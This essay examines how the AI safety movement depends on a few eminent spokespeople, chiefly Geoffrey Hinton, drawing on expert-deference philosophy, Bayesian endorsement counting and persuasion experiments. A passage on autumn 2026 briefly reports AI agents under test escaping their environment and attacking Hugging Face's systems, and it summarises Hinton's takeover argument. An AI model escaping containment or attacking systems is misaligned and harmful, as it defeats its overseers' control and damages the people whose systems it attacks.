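# Risks of an AI safety movement resting on a few eminent spokespeople

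## Who speaks publicly for AI safety

AI safety is a research field, and now also a political cause, that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Hundreds of researchers have signed public warnings about this danger, but journalists and legislators repeatedly turn to a handful of them, above all Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Hinton is the clearest example of an eminent spokesperson, someone the press and politicians treat as speaking for AI safety because of prior fame or scientific standing, whether or not any group chose them. A cause that relies on such people may suffer when one of them makes a mistake or stops speaking publicly.

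Their best-known message is that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that preventing this deserves priority. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The reasoning, as Hinton gave it in an interview (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), is that an AI pursuing almost any goal may form its own subgoals, some of which could lead it to take control from people or get rid of them, even if nobody meant harm.

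### The speakers and their standing

Hinton's standing comes from his scientific work. He spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He left Google in May 2023. When the *New York Times* implied that he had left to criticise the company, he replied in a post, quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), that Google had acted very responsibly and that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google".

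Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. He founded the research institute Mila and, more recently, LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagrees with both of them. He has argued that recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk, Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The award gets all three listened to, but audiences can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

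Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, also has academic standing, though he is less of a public figure than Hinton. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, owes his prominence to the argument itself, which he was making long before it was respectable. He is also far more certain of disaster than the two professors. In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton described Yudkowsky as confident that such a system will wipe everyone out if anybody builds it, and LeCun as confident that people will always stay in control of what they build. Hinton called both positions extreme. His own estimate, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026), is a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI in the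 coming decades. The movement's eminent spokespeople agree that the danger deserves priority but disagree widely about how likely it is.

The heads of AI companies also warn about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both signed the 2023 statement. Elon Musk signed a separate warning letter that year, which Senator Bernie Sanders still brings up (Kashmir Reader, *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI*, 2026). By September 2026, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had backed Anthropic's calls to slow the development of the most advanced models, and technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). These executives know from the inside what the newest systems do, but they also sell them, a conflict of interest that Hinton no longer has. The New Yorker suggested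 that this may make him franker than Altman.

### How they came to the role

No organisation elected or appointed Hinton to speak for AI safety; the press sought him out. By the spring of 2023 many public figures had voiced alarm about AI, including Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. But the Associated Press observed in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) that the concerns of people inside AI research were attracting particular attention. Hinton had helped to invent the technology and now feared it, which made him more newsworthy than a retired statesman like Kissinger. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since he announced his resignation.

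The Nobel Prize cemented Geoffrey Hinton's role as a public spokesman for AI safety. The University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* describes how he spent much of the day of the announcement talking to reporters from what he called a "cheap hotel room with no internet", at one point switching mid-interview between the *Times* and the BBC. He talked about what AI could do for people and also about systems that might eventually take control. Two days later, Confino's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (2024) appeared under a headline that ends with the words "of alarm". When Hinton appeared before a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) in February 2026, the chair introduced him as the Nobel laureate in physics and added, "we'll call him the 'Godfather of AI.'"

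Hinton chose to become a spokesman, and the press then enlarged the role. He told WNYC Studios, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that he had left Google to "blow the whistle", and the notes to The Globe and Mail's *Geoffrey Hinton on AI's future* (2025) describe him as having campaigned since 2023 to convince governments, companies and citizens of the danger. Because nobody appointed him, nobody can instruct him, correct him on the movement's behalf or name a replacement. Much the same is true of Bengio and Russell. Amodei and Altman answer to the boards and investors of their companies, not to the movement.

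### Two events of autumn 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic over concerns that neither company took the dangers seriously, and wrote a post on X that went viral. Sanders, who had already proposed legislation to pause AI development, cited the post in a letter inviting fellow senators to a private briefing with "some of the leading experts in the world". Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, named the three experts Sanders had invited: Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack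 on Hugging Face.

The senators met them behind closed doors on 16 September, in a session scheduled for one hour. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He later told the *Atlantic*, Ma reported, that the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that checks medicines before companies may sell them. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way, and he described regulation as a steering wheel, not a brake. This is a fairly modest demand on government, given the size of the danger he describes.

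Four weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually be made public. In the meantime, they wrote, developers should at first keep such models cut off from outside networks and submit to independent oversight. They added that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord made up of voluntary commitments with no formal means of enforcement.

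Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for an international AI regulator, but there is no sign that either of them wrote it. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, quoted another signatory, the University of Toronto professor David Lie, who said "we drafted this letter" after consulting people in the AI and security communities. Nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian, including Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, whose daily work as co-leads of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme is close to the letter's subject.

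Some coverage of the letter gave Hinton and Bengio more prominence than the other signatories. Riehl's story put them first, although it was Lie who explained the letter. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, left everyone else out of the headline. The Reuters headline led with "around 400 researchers", and The Canadian Press, in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), credited the warning to scientists. Yet the Reuters story named Hinton and Bengio in its first sentence, and BNN Bloomberg's site ran the Canadian Press story with a photograph of Bengio. A year earlier, hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every mental task. SiliconANGLE's headline was *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement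 urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). It also misstated the demand, since AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is less advanced than the superintelligence that the signatories wanted banned. These few headlines don't represent the press as a whole, but they show that coverage of a statement with hundreds of signatories can focus on two of them.

The October letter was also narrower than that treatment suggests. It discussed test environments that leak, and predicted that future incidents would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". A reader could accept all of it and still reject the extinction warning. But with Hinton's name at the top, that reader may well take the letter for a restatement of that warning and judge it accordingly.

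### Three ways to rely on a famous name

Discussions of the movement's dependence on famous people tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that famous names help, because a warning signed by Hinton reaches more people than the same warning without his signature. Hardly anyone would deny this, and by itself it doesn't imply that the movement is very vulnerable, since a cause that loses one form of help can look for another.

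A different claim is that audiences identify the cause with particular people, so that they hear "AI might kill everyone" as "what Hinton thinks". This can happen even when those people are absent. In April 2026 Sanders brought American and Chinese computer scientists to the Capitol for a panel without Hinton. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, all four panellists agreed that prominent warnings from figures including Hinton, who puts the odds at 10% to 20%, were not overstated, and Tegmark put the odds higher. Although the panellists had their own views, the article compared them with Hinton's estimate.

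The events of September 2026 count against the strongest claim, that the movement cannot do without its eminent spokespeople. Before the briefing, warnings from Anthropic insiders little known outside the industry set off what Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described as a panic among lawmakers. One House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency". Coxon had no Nobel Prize but had quit a job at Anthropic, which is a different kind of credential and one that many people could acquire. The example is not clear-cut, though, because when Sanders wanted to use the alarm over Coxon's post to get an hour of senators' time, he invited Hinton.

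It matters which of these claims is true, because each carries a different risk for the movement. If famous names only help, the movement loses little more than a speaker's help when that speaker is discredited. If audiences identify the warning with the speaker, discrediting the speaker may also discredit the warning. If the movement cannot do without these few people, even an honourable retirement harms it.

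### What famous names win, and what they may cost

One argument for famous spokespeople is that they attract attention. Senators have little time and no means of checking a technical argument about neural networks, and a Nobel Prize gives them a reason to listen to one researcher among thousands. In a telephone interview just after hearing of his award, Hinton said he hoped it might make people take his fears more seriously (Nobel Prize, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). Sanders also relies on famous names when he cites Hinton and Bengio to show that the danger goes beyond lost jobs and privacy.

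Famous signatories also make it easier for others to speak. The Center for AI Safety explained its 2023 statement partly by saying that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a public list of names would make it common knowledge that many experts shared that concern. Once Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei had signed, a junior researcher could express worry about extinction with less risk of looking like a crank. An unknown researcher could not have provided this benefit, which does not depend on the signatories being right about the probability of extinction.

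Eminent spokespeople can win AI safety a hearing, but that is still some way from a law. At the April panel, three years after the statement, Sanders complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Less than two weeks after Hinton's briefing, Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November elections.

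Against these gains stand five suspected costs:

1. Side claims and failed forecasts: reporters ask a famous scientist about everything, and a doubtful answer (Hinton's remarks on whether chatbots are conscious) or a missed prediction can draw attention from the warning or give opponents such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a reason to dismiss it.
2. Personal attack: an opponent who would rather not answer the argument can make an ad hominem attack instead, on the speaker's character, motives, age or record.
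3. Message drift: over the years a spokesperson may change position on what the danger is, how likely it is or what governments should do, and the public may take one person's change of mind for a change in the evidence.
4. Succession: Hinton was already 75 when he left Google, and nobody has arranged for his public role to pass to anyone else when he dies, retires or loses his reputation.
5. Concern tied to persons instead of arguments: people who worry about AI because Hinton does may never learn his reasons, and would then have nothing to fall back on if they stopped trusting him.

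## What a famous name adds to an argument, in theory

Few people can check whether advanced AI might kill everyone, so most people reasonably judge the claim partly by who makes it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, calls deference reasonable for people who know little about AI or have not yet spent much time on the arguments. But the experts disagree, and someone who cannot judge the arguments also seems badly placed to judge the experts.

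### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other and the novice has no time to become an expert too. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their competence, including through degrees and prizes
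- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

An expert's arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whether to trust that expert. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice watching a debate can still notice that only one side has an answer to every objection, and may infer that this side knows more, without being able to judge the answers. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as weak evidence, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. Hinton's argument about subgoals is easier for a novice to assess than most, since anyone can see why control would be useful to a machine with almost any goal. It is much harder to tell whether systems trained the way today's are will actually seek control.

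Prizes are a poor guide here, partly because LeCun, who disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about the risk, shares their Turing Award. On Goldman's account, a credential shows that established experts agree someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The Turing and Nobel juries judged work on neural networks, not forecasts about superintelligence.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. By this test Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, has an advantage over the chief executives, and perhaps over LeCun, who became Facebook's head of AI research in 2013. But Goldman worried more about biases shared by a whole field, because a novice can hardly detect them. For instance,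 a research community may habitually overstate its evidence to win funding. Sceptics can make that charge against AI safety researchers, whose grants depend on the danger being real, and safety researchers can make a similar one against everybody who sells AI.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer's expertise from repeated correct predictions, without learning any astronomy. This test works badly for the extinction warning. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to credit Hinton's prediction, and if it survives, that won't refute someone who put the chance of survival at 80% to 90%. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptic's essay,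 doubts whether anyone's forecasts are worth much beyond ten years.

A forecast can sometimes be faulted before the outcome is known. Later notes to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argue that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a "fast take-off", a sudden leap from modest AI to overwhelming AI, because the arguments for it at the time had significant gaps. But a novice has to understand the arguments to see those gaps, which was the original difficulty.

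### Whether building neural networks confers authority on superintelligence

All these tests require some idea of which field a question belongs to. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another while lacking the evidence, the skill or both. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and found no such effects. Pauling, backed by money from vitamin manufacturers, accused the medical establishment of fraud. Ballantyne suspects that celebrated academics can hardly resist trespassing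 because journalists ask them about everything.

Pauling is an easy case because medicine was clearly outside his field. Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields, such as what killed the dinosaurs, a question that palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on. Whether AI might kill or disempower humanity is surely a hybridized question too. Knowledge of machine learning helps predict what future systems will be able to do, but an answer also depends on how recklessly companies will deploy them, whether governments would step in, and how a hostile system could do physical damage. Hinton's and LeCun's careers give them no special expertise in those last three matters.

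A trespasser may be excused if the other field has nothing relevant to add, or if evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter alone, but Ballantyne thinks neither is often true of a question that people still dispute. More commonly, trespassers assume that their skills carry over. He cites experiments in which learning transferred to a similar task but not to a more different one. Boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar sums on paper. Somebody new to a field also lacks the background knowledge needed to notice mistakes, so a trespasser may feel perfectly competent.

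The 2023 essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examines how much of this applies to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Its author had a friend who started worrying about AI because of what Hinton said that May, and wanted to know whether the friend was right to do so. According to the essay, the three men have 30 to 40 years of experience in the field, which alone gives them no more authority than other deep learning experts and less than the people who were then building the newest models. They stand out because they backed neural networks when most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and continued to do so through a period of little progress from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

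The three were right about neural networks, but the essay's author thinks this was partly for the wrong reason. They liked the networks for their resemblance to brains, whereas the networks probably work because they can represent so much in a space of very many dimensions. The three also didn't foresee how fast AI would advance in the few years before 2023. The author would give them more weight than most other sources, but would give any single expert less weight on this question than on most others. The author therefore thinks the friend had moved too far, since nobody understands superintelligence as well as the physicists of the 1940s understood the atomic bomb or as climatologists understand the rate of warming.

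One reader objected to the point about brains. The pioneers imitated the brain because it is highly capable, the reader wrote, and they ended up with highly capable networks, so their reasoning didn't seem mistaken. The author replied that the pioneers had not worked out from first principles why networks would improve with more data and computing power, but conceded that this was a high bar.

The reader seems to have the stronger argument in that exchange. Plenty of inventors don't fully understand why their inventions work. A single bet on neural networks could have succeeded by luck, since somebody had to be on the winning side, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for decades of particular methods that worked. Goldman makes the same point about landing a spacecraft on the Moon, where the number of wrong answers is practically unlimited. Still, this record establishes skill at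 getting networks to learn, which is weak evidence about what a company, a government or a superintelligent machine would do.

The author recalled that Hinton became concerned about superintelligence while working on a training method closer to the brain's, when he concluded that backpropagation, the standard method, was going to beat anything modelled on the brain. This is a judgement about learning algorithms, and few people are better placed to make it. Ballantyne advises experts to give confident answers only to the part of a question that falls in their own field, or to speak conditionally, saying what would follow if another field established a particular claim. By that standard, Hinton can say with authority that machines may come to learn better than people do. His estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction also depends on many judgements on which he is a well-informed amateur,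 and his remarks about whether chatbots are conscious are further still from his field.

Ballantyne's advice is severe, but he suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions. In that case, he suggests they work with experts from the other fields. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. Hinton meets that condition better when he signs a letter with security specialists, as he did in October 2026, than when he gives an interview alone.

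*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post criticizing Ballantyne, raises the question of who draws the boundaries between fields. In AI, who counts as a trespasser depends on the answer. Yudkowsky is trespassing if superintelligence belongs to machine learning, but most professors of machine learning are if it belongs to the much smaller field of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Safety researchers may well conclude from this that their critics haven't seen the evidence, but it could also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read the literature.

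### When three endorsers count as one

Counting the experts on each side is easy to get wrong, though it looks like the simplest of Goldman's tests. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. When an expert, X, endorses a claim, the listener should multiply the odds by this ratio:

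(probability that X endorses the claim if it is true) ÷ (probability that X endorses it if it is false)

If an expert, X, would endorse a true warning 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, X's endorsement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 3. When another expert, Y, then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds again, by the ratio of Y's chance of agreeing with X if the warning is true to Y's chance of agreeing if it is false. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same for true and false warnings.

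Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each independent endorsement triples the odds. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement of how strong Hinton's endorsement is as evidence.

| Endorsements heard | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two, independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 27 to 9 | 75% |
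| Three, who merely repeat one another | 3 to 9 | 25% |

If a scandal makes one of the three independent endorsers worthless as a witness, belief falls from 75% to 50%, which is still far above the 10% the listener started with. If two of the three only repeat the other, discrediting one of those two changes nothing, but discrediting the person they follow returns belief to 10%. If LeCun's denial divides the odds by three, a listener who hears Hinton and Bengio endorse the claim and LeCun deny it ends up at 25%, the same as after a single endorsement.

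Real endorsers are only partly independent of one another. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so the three share a lot of training and probably some blind spots. Yet LeCun reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that Bengio's agreement with Hinton isn't automatic. If the first endorsement triples the odds and each later one multiplies them by only 1.5 because it partly repeats the first, three endorsers raise a listener's probability from 10% to 43%.

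Long lists of signatures are even harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell which signers formed their opinions independently. A junior researcher who signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* because Hinton had signed it may have simply deferred to him. But the researcher may also have privately reached the same conclusion already and been afraid to say so until Hinton signed. In that case, the signature should count as an independent opinion.

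### Spreading the role over more speakers

If relying on three speakers is risky, looking for thirty seems natural. Suppose all speakers hold equal shares of the public's trust in the warning, and each has an independent 10% risk every year of a disgrace that destroys their share. These figures are again illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than drawn from any count of scandals.

On average the movement then loses 10% of its credibility a year, whether it has three speakers or thirty, but the loss varies more from year to year when there are fewer speakers. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the number of speakers. That is about 17 percentage points with three speakers and 5.5 with thirty. With three, most years pass without any loss, but a single disgrace removes a third of the movement's credibility. With thirty, about three speakers are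 disgraced each year on average, and each disgrace removes a thirtieth.

This assumes that one speaker's disgrace leaves the rest untouched. More speakers help only where spillover is limited, spillover being damage to one speaker's credibility that lowers belief in other speakers or in the claim they share. In the extreme case, any scandal discredits everyone, so the movement keeps its credibility through a year only if every speaker avoids scandal. The chance of that is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of speakers, which leaves a 27% chance of losing all credibility with three speakers and a 96% chance with thirty. If each scandal instead reduces every other speaker's credibility by a tenth, the average yearly loss still rises, from about 12% with three speakers to 33% with thirty.

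It is rational for some doubt about one spokesperson to spread to others. If one professor had plagiarised a thesis, this would be little reason to doubt the others, but if Hinton's argument about subgoals contained a mistake, everybody who relies on that argument ought to lose some credibility. A bias throughout the field, of the kind Goldman feared, would justify still more doubt. Audiences may not draw these distinctions, and only experiments can show how much damage attacks on a messenger do.

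The example's least realistic assumption is that speakers share trust equally. If one speaker holds half the trust and twenty-nine others split the rest equally, the standard deviation without spillover is about 15 points, almost as high as with three equal speakers. A letter with 400 signatures does not spread trust very widely among the signatories if the headline names Hinton and Bengio.

### Who goes by the source and who by the argument

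So far this section has assumed a listener who weighs testimony carefully. One of the best-known psychological accounts of how people respond to it in practice, the elaboration likelihood model, distinguishes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think the arguments through, while people on the peripheral route go by cues such as the speaker's expertise or likability. Which route they take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the matter.

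In an early test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of making students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. Half the students had read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them; the others had read that the changes were ten years off. Half believed the recording was based on a report by a national commission led by a Princeton professor, and half believed it was based on a report by a local high school class. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics, and half heard weak ones, such as a story about the author's friend, who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

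The researchers put the students' attitudes on a common scale, on which higher numbers mean more support for the exam. A comparison group that heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the change would come | Expert source, strong arguments | Expert source, weak arguments | Non-expert source, strong arguments | Non-expert source, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
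| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam were persuaded by the quality of the arguments. Strong arguments worked as well when attributed to schoolchildren as to the commission, and weak ones were unpersuasive even under the commission's name. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered more, and the commission's weak arguments persuaded students nearly as well as its strong ones. Other experiments found much the same with different cues. Chaiken (1980) found that uninvolved students responded to how likable the speaker was, while involved students responded to the number of arguments. In a 1983 experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, people reading an advertisement went by its claims if they expected to choose that kind of product soon, and by its celebrity endorser if they had no plans to buy one.

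The 1981 figures also show that the expert name had little effect by itself. Only two groups were reliably more favourable than the students who had heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to take. Students the exam wouldn't affect were more favourable when the message came from the commission than when it came from the high school, but not reliably more favourable than those who had heard nothing. It also seems that a spokesman can lose credibility by arguing badly. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a wider gap than the one between the commission and the schoolchildren (6.8 against 5.7).

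A few experiments with students are limited evidence. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes the results of studies of this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable", and a campus exam is very different from human extinction. If the pattern does carry over, however, most of the public is like the students for whom the exam was ten years away. A danger in "the coming decades" gives them little reason to work through an argument about subgoals, so they will go by Hinton's name. His remark in September 2026 that Congress might have only a year left could push some people towards the arguments, as the nearer date did in Missouri. Senators already have every reason to care, but the central route also requires the ability to assess the arguments.

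The route by which people are persuaded affects how long their concern lasts. Reviewing earlier research, Petty and colleagues reported that attitudes formed through the central route tend to endure and to predict behavior, while those formed through the peripheral route tend to fade. Someone who has understood the argument about subgoals has what Alvin Goldman calls direct justification, and can keep believing the conclusion even if every famous person who endorses it is disgraced.

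### Stars by default

So few people hold the role partly because of how movements are organised. The American feminist Jo Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, described how this happened to the women's liberation movement, which had rejected leaders on principle. Reporters still wanted to know what the movement thought. Freeman knew of only three ways to establish the opinion of a large group: a vote, a survey, or a meeting that chooses spokespeople. The movement used none of them to communicate with the public, so the press turned to women who had caught the public eye for other reasons. Most of these women said that they represented nobody, but they became the movement's "stars" anyway.

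Freeman saw two bad consequences. The movement could not remove a star because it had not appointed her, and "only the press can choose not to listen". Other women also resented the stars and attacked them, sometimes viciously. A woman attacked in this way either left the movement or stopped feeling responsible to it, so the movement lost whatever influence it still had over her. AI safety researchers could lose influence over Hinton in the same way if they denounce him in public for a stray remark.

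AI safety has no official spokespeople either, so reporters ring Hinton. But Freeman's movement rejected leaders on principle, whereas AI safety never set up a way to choose them. Her stars also owed their role mainly to publicity, while Hinton's authority rests largely on his science. That authority is partly personal, of the kind the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic, but he would keep most of it even if he fell out with every safety organisation.

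Freeman's remedies are therefore only partly useful. She recommended that groups choose people for particular tasks by democratic procedures, hold them responsible to those who chose them, share authority widely and rotate the tasks, though not so fast that nobody learns to do them well. Not all feminists agreed; Black Rose's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), a reply to Freeman, called her article destructive and said it distorted the purpose of small leaderless groups. AI safety organisations could follow her advice by electing a panel of spokespeople with fixed terms, which would give reporters an official contact. The panel could correct a misleading claim on the movement's behalf and replace a member who made one. But it could not stop a newspaper from preferring a Nobel laureate. To get the same attention, panel members would need reputations of their own, which take far longer to acquire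 than a seat.

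## Experiments on discredited messengers

Researchers can discredit a scientist in front of an audience and measure how far people's trust in the scientist and belief in the scientist's claim fall. Trust usually falls a lot. Belief falls sharply in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and the difference seems to depend on whether people had any other reason to accept the claim. The AI safety movement could cope with the public thinking less of Geoffrey Hinton, but it would be in much more trouble if the public also stopped believing the warning that AI could cause human extinction.

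### Attacking the scientist or the evidence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared personal attacks on scientists with criticism of their evidence. The researchers gave 439 American college students a list of 24 scientific claims, half of which were there only to disguise the study's purpose. They made up the other 12, mostly about medicine, or chose them for their obscurity, so that nobody would already have an opinion. Each of these 12 came from a named "Dr." with no public reputation. Six stood alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both.

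In one experiment, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some students then read that Martinez's study had no control group. Others read that an ethics committee had caught him fabricating data, either in the foot powder research or in an earlier paper. Still others read that he had worked for over eight years as a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer, that his degree came from a university with very low standards, or that many researchers in his field thought him sloppy.

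The students rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". They were told to judge whether the claim was true and to ignore their opinion of the researcher. Barnes and colleagues compared these ratings with the claim's average rating when it stood alone. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table gives the average loss of support in points. Cohen's d, in brackets, expresses the same loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings varied.

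| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Degree from a poor university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The four most damaging attacks did about equal harm, with no statistically reliable difference between them, so consultancy fees hurt the claim about as much as a missing control group did. This contradicted the researchers' predictions that criticism of the evidence would do more harm than any purely personal attack, and that a combination of the two would do the most. Barnes and colleagues explain the results with a theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Fraud and consultancy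 fees raise doubts about a scientist's integrity and benevolence, while a poor degree raises doubts only about ability, which people seem to mind less. A second attack adds little once the first has destroyed most of the trust.

There are reasons to be cautious about the weak effect of the attacks on ability. The experiment partly compared strong accusations with weak ones, since "Many researchers think he is sloppy" is gossip, whereas a finding of fraud by an ethics committee is highly authoritative. This can't fully explain the result, because the conflict of interest was also a fairly mild charge and did as much damage as fraud. But the students' response to the sloppiness charge would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold if the researchers hadn't tightened it to account for running six tests. An earlier study by Wolters and colleagues also found nearly the reverse,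 with a researcher's methods mattering much more than the source of funding. Barnes and colleagues suggest that differences in participants or measures might explain the discrepancy.

The participants reasonably held Martinez's past fraud against his claim, since they had only his word for it. An attack on Hinton should do far less damage among people who know his argument or know who else signed the extinction warning, but anyone who knows the warning only as "what Hinton thinks" is in much the same position as the participants.

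Campaigners can make this worse by relying on a spokesperson's Nobel Prize. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of experiments on fallacies, describes a theory that abusive personal attacks seem reasonable when they imitate legitimate challenges to someone's authority. If campaigners argue that people should worry about AI because a Nobel laureate does, it is fair to question the laureate's motives.

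These results all come from single sentences about strangers, which participants read once and rated immediately. In a blog post about the study, Barnes and his co-authors asked others to replicate the effect, preferably with different materials and methods.

### Speakers who ignore their own advice

People who ask others to make sacrifices invite questions about their own conduct. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans, recruited online, to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher with over 150 publications. The researcher advises the audience to fly less and use less energy at home. He also recommends either a carbon tax or one of five other public policies, such as more nuclear power, depending on the participant. Then somebody asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version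 he has a modest house and a low bill, and in the other he has a large house and a high bill and has not yet invested in efficient appliances.

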